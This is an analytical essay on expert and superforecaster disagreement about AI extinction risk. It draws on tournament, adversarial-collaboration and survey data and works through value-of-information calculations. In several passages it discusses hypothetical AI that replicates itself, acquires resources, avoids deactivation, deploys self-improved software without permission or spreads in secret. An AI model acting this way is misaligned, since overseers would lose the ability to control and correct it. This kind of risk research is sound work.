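Forecasts of economic growth seem to give more support to the idea that disagreement over extinction risk follows beliefs about rapid capability growth. The experts' probability of transformative economic growth by 2100 was nine times the superforecasters', a gap about as large as the one in extinction risk. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger called this one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions and "a key mechanism underlying the differences in belief about risk". He pointed out that people could agree about AI's abilities and still disagree about whether the economy would absorb them suddenly, or gradually and under regulation.

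But the experts' 25% came from five people. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey, their median was 5%, compared with 3% for superforecasters. Hadshar notes that the survey answers are also inconsistent with each other. The AI experts gave a 15% chance of transformative growth by 2070 but only 5% by 2100, even though the later deadline includes the earlier period. The experts' median therefore ranged from less than twice to nine times the superforecasters', depending on when and how the organisers asked.

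### More and less worried forecasters

Experts and superforecasters differ in more than their beliefs about AI, so the organisers also ranked forecasters by their estimates of AI risk and looked for questions on which the medians of the most worried third and the least worried third were far apart. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that for the short run "you just don't really see much". Even among the experts, those who expected different trends in the cost of the largest training runs did not disagree much about risk.

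Karger and colleagues similarly found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. They think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

Karger also mentions a more charitable reading, which is that an exponential curve and a flat line can look alike near the beginning. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself in 2045 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The similarity of the short-run forecasts counts against the idea that worried people simply expect faster progress in the next few years. It is weak evidence about beliefs in fast takeoff or recursive self-improvement, because the short-run questions covered too early a period.

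### If AGI did arrive

The tournament had no conditional questions about extinction, but in the survey afterwards participants estimated the chance of human extinction assuming that AGI, or transformative growth, had arrived by 2070. Combined with the survey's other answers, these estimates allow a rough version of the substitution test. The last two rows below apply the earlier formula for overall risk to the medians that Hadshar reports.

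| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI | 1% | 6% |
| Chance of transformative growth by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, given that growth | 1% | 3% |
| Overall risk with the other group's chance of AGI | 0.29% | 1.65% |
| Overall risk with the other group's chance of growth | 0.32% | 1.87% |

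The first row differs from the headline medians because it covers only people who answered the survey.

The calculation of the 0.29% starts with the superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI and 1% risk if it arrives. These contribute 0.13 percentage points to their overall 0.225%, which implies a risk of about 0.11% if AGI does not arrive. Raising the chance of AGI to the experts' 20% gives 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11%, or 0.29%. This closes less than 4% of the gap in percentage points. The most effective of the four substitutions, giving the experts the superforecasters' chance of AGI, closes about a fifth.

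Even if the superforecasters had been certain of AGI, their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would have been 1%, still half the experts' overall estimate. If both groups assume AGI, the gap between their estimates grows from about 1.8 percentage points to 5, while the ratio shrinks from about nine to six, or to three if they assume transformative growth. Beliefs about AGI and growth therefore explain some of the relative difference, but on these figures most of the disagreement is about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

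This calculation is crude. Medians don't have to combine the way one person's probabilities should, and the unconditional and conditional questions defined extinction slightly differently. The survey didn't reward accuracy, and only 21 to 23 AI experts answered. A proper test would repeat the calculation for each person. Still, the medians would have to be badly misleading for the result to resemble Alice and Bob's.

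Beliefs about speed could still explain some of the disagreement, given the answers for 2200. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI experts put it at 6% and 7%. Apparently the superforecasters thought most of the danger would come more than thirty years after AGI, and the experts thought most of it would come sooner. Perhaps the superforecasters expected a slower takeoff, or expected people to keep control for several decades and then lose it. The survey had no question that distinguished between these explanations.

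### Self-improvement in the written arguments

Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments. Recursive self-improvement appears in several of the rationales that Hadshar quotes, always as a reason for higher estimates. One team guessed that 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, would let AI contribute enough to AI research to start a feedback loop. Another said a system could grow without new chip factories by spreading to existing cloud computers and by finding algorithms that get more intelligence out of the same hardware.

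Teams used self-improvement to answer the objection that people would see dangerous AI coming, arguing that it might emerge too suddenly. They also argued that a system that kept improving could invent ways to kill billions of people, in response to the objection that AI would have no practical means of doing so. Teams cited fast takeoff when arguing that developers would get only a few chances to give AI the right goals and that humans would struggle to stay in control.

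Hadshar lists no arguments against sudden emergence under that heading. The people with low estimates mostly disputed other parts of the case. Some thought current methods would stall before reaching AGI, so they had little reason to consider what AGI might do to itself. Others thought that regulators would step in, that nobody would give AI control of critical systems, or that AI would have no ill intent.

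Many participants argued that killing almost everyone is extremely hard. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and one team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. This is a good argument that extinction is much less likely than a catastrophe in which AI kills 10% of people, but it doesn't explain much of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a bit less than a fifth, so most of the gap was already present in their forecasts of catastrophe.

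On timelines, one team thought its main disagreement was between "projecting from very recent trends" and "taking the long view", as Hadshar quotes it. Some members looked at the impressive models of the previous year or two, while the others looked at some 75 years of AI research in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Another team pointed out that growth which will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and that nobody can tell during the early rise when it will slow. Forecasts of AI progress here depend on which period of history people trust as a guide, so it is hard to separate the explanation based on expected growth from the one based on habits of judgment.

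Karger said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris that the more worried participants expected faster progress, doubted that AI would share human values, and thought people would keep using ever more powerful systems. The less worried participants expected progress to slow and were more hopeful on the other two points. Research assistants drew these themes from millions of words of debate, so the themes indicate what participants argued about but not how much each argument changed their forecasts.

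### Did the participants know enough about AI?

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote afterwards that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey found no way to get them to look closely enough to understand the opposing view, but partly succeeded with one person who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. That person became more open to the idea after McCluskey pointed them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but probably had other doubts that never came up.

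McCluskey also blamed the format. With 59 questions and instructions to concentrate on at least 15, participants had little time for the most important ones. McCluskey would have preferred to discuss when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful it would become. This gives the growth explanation some support from someone who watched the arguments, though it is only a guess and concerns big impact rather than extinction.

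The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the largest training run already looked too low, since training GPT-4 had probably cost about $60 million. Commenters on his blog who said they had taken part in the tournament criticized the quality of discussion. One said that only about a third of their group joined in. Another remembered someone forecasting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born. Although a few absurd answers have little effect on a median, it would be affected if most participants had barely thought about the subject.

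Ignorance about AI doesn't obviously explain the whole gap, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The experts may also have had biases. About 42% of them had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

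It is also unclear which way recruitment distorted the results. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the superforecasters who joined may have been more worried than most. But the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

Like the 2023 collaboration, a later study could test the complaint about ignorance by having people with opposing views focus only on AI for several weeks, then checking whether each side could explain the other's arguments. If ignorance were the main problem, the superforecasters' estimates should rise as they learned more. To also test the growth explanation, the study would need conditional forecasts for recursive self-improvement, which neither the tournament nor its follow-up survey collected.

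## Whether signs of self-improvement would close the gap

Unlike in the tournament, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration discussed only AI and gave conditional forecasts for a range of events, including AI improving itself. If the two sides disagree about risk because they hold different beliefs about self-improvement, finding out whether it has begun should bring their risk estimates much closer together.

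### Eight weeks of argument

The institute chose the skeptic group from people in the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, written good rationales and worked well with others. For the concerned group, it looked for people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI.

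The project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls, each an hour long.

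At the end, the institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's summary of the other side mostly matched that side's own. The concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps, considered it very hard to kill everyone, and wanted evidence beyond theory. The skeptics could list fast progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and the pressure on companies to be incautious. One skeptic, Kim, also listed the argument that self-improvement would make AI's future abilities hard to predict.

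Listing an argument requires fairly little understanding of it, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, this evidence is much better than the tournament's, and the estimates barely moved. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptic group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some participants attributed their changes to the news rather than to the discussions. If the skeptics' estimates had been low mainly because they didn't know the arguments, 80 hours of work should have raised their median by more than 0.02 percentage points.

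The strict definition of existential catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

### How much an answer would teach someone

The participants and the institute proposed about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 "flash" questions, meant to take about ten minutes each, and four questions that got about an hour each. All but one, on transformative growth, concerned events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The institute then used those two answers and the participant's overall risk estimate to calculate the risk if the event did not happen.

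These answers are enough to calculate VOI, the reduction in uncertainty that someone expects. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux:

VOI = H(U) − [P(C) × H(U|C) + P(not C) × H(U|not C)]

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, it equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), here with base-10 logarithms. It is zero for someone who is certain either way and reaches its maximum of about 0.30 for someone who gives a probability of 50%.

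Take Pascal, a member of the concerned group, on the question tagged "AI writes AI". It asked whether by 2030 an AI would, without being asked, write AI software that is better at writing AI software, and deploy it without asking permission. Pascal gave this a 75% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 9% overall, 10% if it happened and 6% if it didn't. The calculation is:

1. Pascal's uncertainty now is H(9%) = 0.13139.
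2. After a "yes" it would be H(10%) = 0.14118, and after a "no" it would be H(6%) = 0.09857.
3. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.75 × 0.14118 + 0.25 × 0.09857 = 0.13053.
4. The VOI is 0.13139 − 0.13053 = 0.00086.

Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of Pascal's uncertainty about it, which measures 0.13139. The answer to this question would remove about 0.66% of that uncertainty on average. Pascal finds self-improvement of this kind somewhat alarming but already thinks it is likely, so a "yes" would not be much of a surprise.

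The answers to some questions would not change a person's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the results, gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the risk at 3% whether or not AI played a large part in major cyberattacks. The value of information (VOI) of that question is therefore zero for her.

Comparing the two groups by value of information (VOI) as a percentage of its maximum is fairer than comparing raw VOI, because someone with a very low risk estimate has little uncertainty for new information to remove. The maximum VOI is 0.24 for someone who puts the risk at 25% and 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%, about seventy times less.

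### The strongest crux

The forecasting question that did best on VOD, the measure that compares two people, was whether the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant:

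| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To calculate VOD we need a measure of disagreement. The institute's measure is how much each person would gain in forecasting score by switching to the other's estimate, if the other were right. For two estimates a and b, the gains add up to:

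disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

This accounts for both the difference and the ratio between the estimates. VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known. Calculating that expectation requires a single probability for the crux, so the institute takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22.17% for Blake and Yael.

Their disagreement is 0.493 now. It would be 0.696 after a "yes" and 0.401 after a "no", which gives an expected value of 0.466, or 5.35% less than now. The institute also describes this as a reduction of 1.22 percentage points, but that figure applies the 5.35% to the gap of 22.7 points. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

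The strongest crux would push Blake and Yael further apart if METR did find these abilities, so the expected agreement comes from the more likely case in which it doesn't. Most of the expected convergence between the group medians also comes from that case, with the median concerned participant's risk estimate falling from 25% to 22.78% after years without such a finding. A finding would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the skeptics gave it only a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%.

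The convergence also depends on the probability that VOD uses for the finding. By Yael's own figures, the possible rise to 30.5% and the possible fall to 19.4% balance exactly when weighted by their probabilities, so Yael doesn't expect to become less worried on average. VOD is positive because it is calculated with a lower probability of the finding than Yael's, which makes the fall more likely. In effect, it is a partial substitution test in which each person moves some way towards the other's probability. In a full test, replacing Yael's 31.5% with Blake's 15% lowers Yael's risk estimate to 21.1% and closes 8% of the gap. Replacing Blake's 15% with Yael's 31.5% leaves Blake's risk estimate at 0.20%.

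This crux was the best for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions. "AI writes AI" came next, with seven pairs.

Individual reactions to a METR finding varied a lot, though:

- Gus and Kim, both skeptics, would go up to 5%, from 0.5% and 0.02%. Gus thought it would mean people were designing systems that were hard to control and on the way to acting independently.
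- Xander, a concerned participant, would add ten points to a baseline of 35% because the finding would mean shorter timelines.
- Ume, also in the concerned group, would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a system able to do all this would probably show it openly only if it had the right goals.
- James, a skeptic, thought the abilities might be very weak, and that a finding would lead people to work harder on safety. He also pointed out that the question didn't require AI to be able to improve itself.

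James's last point matters for the growth explanation because Xander's reasoning connects the finding to faster progress, while Gus's is about control. An AI could copy itself across rented computers without becoming smarter, and one that rapidly improved itself might never try to escape. So the best crux in the collaboration is only indirectly about rapid capability growth.

### The self-improvement questions

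Two other questions come closer. "AI writes AI" is about a single act of unauthorised self-improvement. "Fast AI efficiency gains" is about whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a leading benchmark in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month. It doesn't mention self-improvement, but Rosenberg and colleagues think such a fall would be very unlikely unless AI had found extraordinary ways to make itself more efficient, and they say both groups tended to read the question that way.

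"AI coding" asked whether AI would be able to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines before 2030. Self-improvement would probably need this ability.

| Medians | AI writes AI | Fast AI efficiency gains | AI coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, concerned | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Chance, skeptics | 2% | 2% | 70% |
| Risk if it happens, concerned | 30% | 32% | 25% |
| Risk if it happens, skeptics | 0.21% | 0.30% | 0.12% |
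| Risk if it doesn't, concerned | 20.71% | 23.06% | 16% |
| Risk if it doesn't, skeptics | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Disagreement removed, median pair | 1.58% | 1.43% | −1.01% |

The institute also gives the concerned group's chance of fast efficiency gains as 16.5% in one place, which makes little difference here. The negative figure for AI coding means the median pair would expect to disagree slightly more once they knew the answer.

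Of the 18 people who answered, 17 would become more worried if "AI writes AI" happened, and one would not change. Both sides agree that self-improvement is dangerous, which seems to support the growth explanation, but they disagree widely about how dangerous it is. The skeptics' median risk estimate would double to 0.21%, while the concerned group's would be 30%, over 140 times as high.

The substitution test shows how little the different probabilities matter. By the formula for overall risk, the concerned group's medians imply 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 20.71%, or 21.6%. Swapping in the skeptics' 2% gives 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 20.71%, or 20.9%. The results for all three questions are:

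| | AI writes AI | Fast AI efficiency gains | AI coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group's overall risk | 21.6% | 24.4% | 21.9% |
| With the skeptics' chance of the event | 20.9% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Skeptics' overall risk | 0.102% | 0.104% | 0.12% |
| With the concerned group's chance | 0.111% | 0.130% | 0.12% |

If the concerned group adopted the skeptics' probability of the event, the gap would shrink by about 3% for "AI writes AI" and 5% for fast efficiency gains. If the skeptics adopted the concerned group's probability, the gap would shrink by at most 0.1%, although the skeptics' risk estimate would rise by a quarter for efficiency gains. For AI coding, the substitution widens the gap, because the skeptics thought the event slightly more likely than the concerned group did.

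As with the tournament's figures, these medians may come from different people, so the group's implied overall risk differs by question. Not everyone answered every question, and people revised their overall estimates during the project. For example, Yael's baseline was 22.9% on the METR question but 17.5% on one about robotics.

But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. Suppose the skeptics became certain that AI would write better AI by 2030 and the concerned group became certain that it wouldn't. Their median forecasts would then be 0.21% and 20.71%, which leaves 95% of the original gap in percentage points. If their conditional forecasts are close to these, their disagreement about the chance of self-improvement by 2030 can't be the main source of the gap.

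The skeptics' answers on efficiency gains are a bit puzzling. The institute says nearly all participants would see such gains as a bad sign, and the skeptics' median risk is three times as high with the gains as without them. Yet their median VOI for the question is practically zero, which suggests that about half of them would hardly change their estimates. The tripling probably comes from comparing medians from different people.

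### Pascal and Ash

"AI writes AI" was a much better crux for Pascal and Ash than for the median pair, removing 21.71% of their disagreement compared with 1.58%. The institute chose these two because their VOIs for this question were the medians of their groups. Ash, a skeptic, gave the event a 10% chance and put the risk at 0.1% overall, 0.12% if the event happened and 0.098% if it didn't.

Since these figures come from two real people, they allow a proper substitution test:

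- With Ash's 10% chance of self-improvement, Pascal's risk estimate falls from 9% to 6.4%. This closes 29% of the gap.
- With Pascal's 75%, Ash's estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.114%. This closes less than 0.2% of the gap.

Beliefs about self-improvement explain a fair amount of why Pascal's estimate is high, but almost none of why Ash's is low. Ash would barely be more worried if AI were already rewriting itself without permission. A question can still produce a large VOD if two people disagree strongly about whether something will happen and it would change at least one person's risk estimate. This is one pair out of 121, and an unusual one, because Pascal's 75% is far above the concerned group's median of 10%.

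The institute also has a variant of VOI that combines one group's reactions with the other's probabilities. For "AI writes AI", using the concerned group's probabilities raises the skeptics' median VOI ninefold, to 0.0000082, which is still tiny next to the maximum of 0.0034 for someone who puts the risk at 0.1%. The same change raises the VOI of the METR question about 120-fold and moves it from eighth to second in the skeptics' ranking. If the concerned group is right about the next few years, the skeptics should learn more from a demonstration that AI can survive on its own than from one that it can improve itself.

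### Other abilities

Four more questions about what AI would be able to do by 2030 give a similar picture:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Disagreement removed, median pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.81% |
| An AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 0.74% |
| AI alone writes five review articles in good journals and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 0% |
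| An AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems, unsolved in 2023 | 10% | 20% | −1.64% |

The skeptics weren't uniformly pessimistic about AI progress. Their median forecast was twice the concerned group's for mathematics and slightly higher for coding, so it is hard to attribute their low risk estimates to underrating what AI will soon be able to do.

The robotics question did better by this measure than either self-improvement question, perhaps because several skeptics thought AI would need physical abilities to be really dangerous. But the pattern varies between people. Flint, a skeptic, put the chance of such a robot at 75% and the risk at 1.1% with or without it. Yael put the chance at 33%, and the risk at 21% with the robot and 15.8% without it. If Yael accepted Flint's forecast of progress, Yael's risk estimate would rise from 17.5% to 19.7%, further from Flint's.

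### How much these forecasts can show

Answers from participants at two extremes may reveal little about people with moderate views. Someone who puts the risk at 3%, for example, might attribute nearly all of it to a possible intelligence explosion. The groups are also too small for fine distinctions. The institute repeatedly resampled its participants to see how much the rankings depended on chance. For the concerned group, the question about fast efficiency gains ranked near the bottom in the original data but did about as well as many other questions in the new samples. The difference between 1.58% and 1.43% in the table above therefore means very little.

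All three questions in that table were flash questions, which forecasters had only ten minutes to consider. When the institute asked the same question in both ten-minute and one-hour versions, the answers sometimes changed considerably. The concerned group's median chance of a METR finding was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. On a question about AI causing two increasingly deadly disasters, their median risk if those disasters happened was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour. Outright contradictions were rare, however. The institute dropped only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts for being incoherent or implausibly certain.

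The wording of "AI writes AI" is a bigger problem. It combines self-improvement with acting without permission, so people may have found it alarming mainly because the AI was out of control. It also sets no minimum size for the improvement and doesn't require the new software to improve itself in turn. A skeptic could picture a program making a small change to its own code, while a concerned participant pictures the start of an intelligence explosion. Their conditional forecasts might then differ widely even if they would react the same way to the same event. "Fast AI efficiency gains" is better because a hundredfold improvement in a month is hard to dismiss as minor, but it could still be a single jump on one benchmark.

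Concerned participants put the risk at 20.71% without self-improvement by 2030, but they could still have been expecting it in 2035, so we can't infer from their answer how worried they would be if it never happened. The 2030 deadline is less likely to explain the skeptics' 0.21%, because self-improvement by then would leave AI seventy years to become dangerous before the end of the century.

We also shouldn't expect low estimates to move very far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because their estimate would then already have to be above 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues mention this as one reason why no question removed much of the disagreement.

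This ceiling applies only to expected changes, so a skeptic can still react strongly to an unlikely event. A skeptic who puts the overall risk at 0.1% and the chance of self-improvement at 2% could consistently put the risk at up to 5% if self-improvement happened. The skeptics' median estimate for that case was 0.21%. In the institute's invented example, Alice says explosive growth is improbable but would be terrifying. Most of the skeptics did not take that view of self-improvement, though they could have done so consistently.

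The institute asked about each event separately, so no one gave forecasts for combinations of events. A skeptic who would worry little about self-improvement alone might be very worried if AI were also evading shutdown and becoming a hundred times more efficient. The small effects of single events may therefore understate the effect of several together.

### The argument about takeoff

None of the forecasting questions covered how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it, but three participants debated this on the forum. Their exchange shows where they disagreed about self-improvement itself.

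Kim argued that positive feedback is common in technology and usually doesn't lead to an explosion. Books spread knowledge that helped people print more books, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim distinguished "subcritical" feedback, which dies down, from "supercritical" feedback, which keeps accelerating. This distinction is much the same as the one between slower and explosive growth in Ord's model.

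Kim also doubted that a shortage of brainpower was holding AI research back. The leading companies each had a few hundred very able researchers, and could have hired far more from the millions of very able people in the world if it had been worth the cost. An AI researcher that cost as much as a human one might therefore change little, though Kim accepted that cheaper ones would be "a different story".

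Xander replied that digital researchers would be much cheaper than human ones. GPT-4 had written long programs for Xander for a dollar or two. Companies couldn't easily hire a thousand times more people, because they would have to find talented physicists and mathematicians, persuade them to change careers and train them. Xander also argued that new ideas had always been the main limit on economic growth. In the past, more people produced more ideas, which produced the resources to support more people, but each cycle took a human generation. Data centres could add digital researchers much faster.

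Dean, another skeptic, objected that the hardware didn't exist. He was 90% confident that OpenAI couldn't run millions of copies of GPT-4 at once, and thought that doing so would probably take over 10% of all the data-centre graphics chips sold in the previous year. He also thought manufacturers probably couldn't increase their output fivefold with existing capacity. Even if a human-level AI invented better chipmaking machines, people would still have to build them and the factories, so he expected progress over years rather than months.

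Dean's objection is strong against a takeoff that relies on new hardware, but weaker against one that comes from better algorithms, because these let the same chips do more work. The fast efficiency gains question covered this possibility, and the skeptics gave it a 2% chance. But they put the risk at only 0.30% even if it happened, so doubts about takeoff can't be their only reason for low estimates.

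Kim's forecasts support the same conclusion. Kim argued against a rapid takeoff but said that a METR finding would raise the risk 250-fold, to 5%, because a single mistake or one malicious person could release an AI that spread like a virus and worked in secret. Kim gave such a finding a 0.1% chance. Kim would have been most alarmed by an AI that people couldn't find or switch off, even if it never became much more intelligent.

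## Surveys that ask AI researchers about an intelligence explosion

The 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration depended on a few dozen AI experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers. Its surveys cover both an intelligence explosion and human extinction, so they could show whether the researchers who expect an explosion are also the ones who worry about extinction.

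### Three rounds of one survey

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with mostly the same questions. Each time it emailed people who had recently published in leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a journal article published in October 2025, covered the two later rounds.

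| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions. In 2023, about 880 of the 2,778 respondents each got one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, so about 300 people answered each one.

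### Three questions about an explosion

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes the wording of all three questions. One presents a version of Good's argument, which says that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, "including further progress in AI". This feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, according to the argument. Respondents then answered the question "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

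| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Number of answers | 232 | 386 | 299 |

(Anyone checking these figures in the journal article should know that one of its charts has the percentages backwards, with "quite likely" next to 0–20%.)

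In 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be right, 24% gave it an about even chance, and 47% gave it a lower chance. The answers can sound like support or doubt depending on which side the middle group is added to, since 53% gave the argument at least an about even chance and 71% gave it an about even chance or less.

The wording also makes the argument fairly easy to accept. Its conclusion is only that feedback "could" speed up progress tenfold, so someone who thinks this is possible but improbable might still call the argument broadly correct. Someone might also accept it while doubting that AI will ever do nearly all research and development. In one caption, Grace and colleagues present the answers as views on whether progress does become ten times faster within five years of HLMI, a stronger claim than the one respondents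 read.

The other two questions avoid this problem by telling people to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then asking for probabilities:

- Speed-up: how likely is it that the pace of "global technological improvement will dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence? The median answers in 2023 were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.
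- Superintelligence: how likely are machines to become "vastly better than humans at all professions"? The medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

The medians were the same in all three rounds, except that the thirty-year figure for superintelligence was 50% in 2016.

The superintelligence question comes closest to measuring beliefs about takeoff speed. The typical researcher seems to expect machines to far surpass people eventually, but probably not within two years of matching them. However, AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine only slightly better than a human surgeon, but costing a thousandth as much, would meet that standard for surgery. So some of the 60% may reflect an expectation of cheap machines rather than extremely intelligent ones.

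Researchers disagreed a lot about takeoff speed. In 2016, the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 25% for the chance of superintelligence within two years, and from 5% to 50% for the chance of the speed-up within two years. Differences this large could in principle produce large differences in risk estimates.

### Extremely bad outcomes and extinction

Everyone in the 2023 survey received a question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. Each person also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

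| Outcome (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad effect in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, because AI Impacts also counted disempowerment and most of its questions had no deadline.

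The researchers' answers varied widely around the averages. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reused the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question to compare them with those of 241 language models. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on the question about HLMI's long-run effects, one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. Yet 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

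This disagreement can't be due to doubts about whether HLMI will arrive, since respondents were told to assume that it would when they answered the question about its effects. In the previous round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance. Beliefs about when HLMI will arrive could still matter if people think that early HLMI would be more dangerous, and so could beliefs about what happens afterwards, including whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

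The extinction answers are also slightly illogical. Humanity losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than from AI advances overall. But the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. After the 2022 round, AI Impacts suggested that this could be chance, since different people answered the two questions. It could also come from people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general statement. Chance is a less convincing explanation for 2023, when many more people answered and the means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. The wording apparently gave people a reason to worry that they hadn't thought of, or made it more vivid.

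### Whether the same people hold both views

In 2023, 53% of researchers gave the intelligence explosion argument a roughly even chance or better of being correct, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These totals don't show how many researchers did both, which could be anywhere from none to all of the 38%.

The totals do set limits, though. Let a be the share of people who accept the explosion argument and b the share who give a high risk. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two shares. And if the shares add up to more than 100%, some people must belong to both groups:

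max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(a, b)

For example, 53% accepted the argument in the loose sense, and 51% put the chance of disaster from loss of control at 10% or more. At least 4% must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 104%, and the overlap can't exceed 51%, the smaller figure. The table gives these limits for four combinations, along with the overlap expected if the two beliefs were unrelated.

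| View of the explosion argument | Outcome given at least 10% | Smallest overlap | If unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely or quite likely (29%) | Extremely bad effect of HLMI (38%) | 0% | 11% | 29% |
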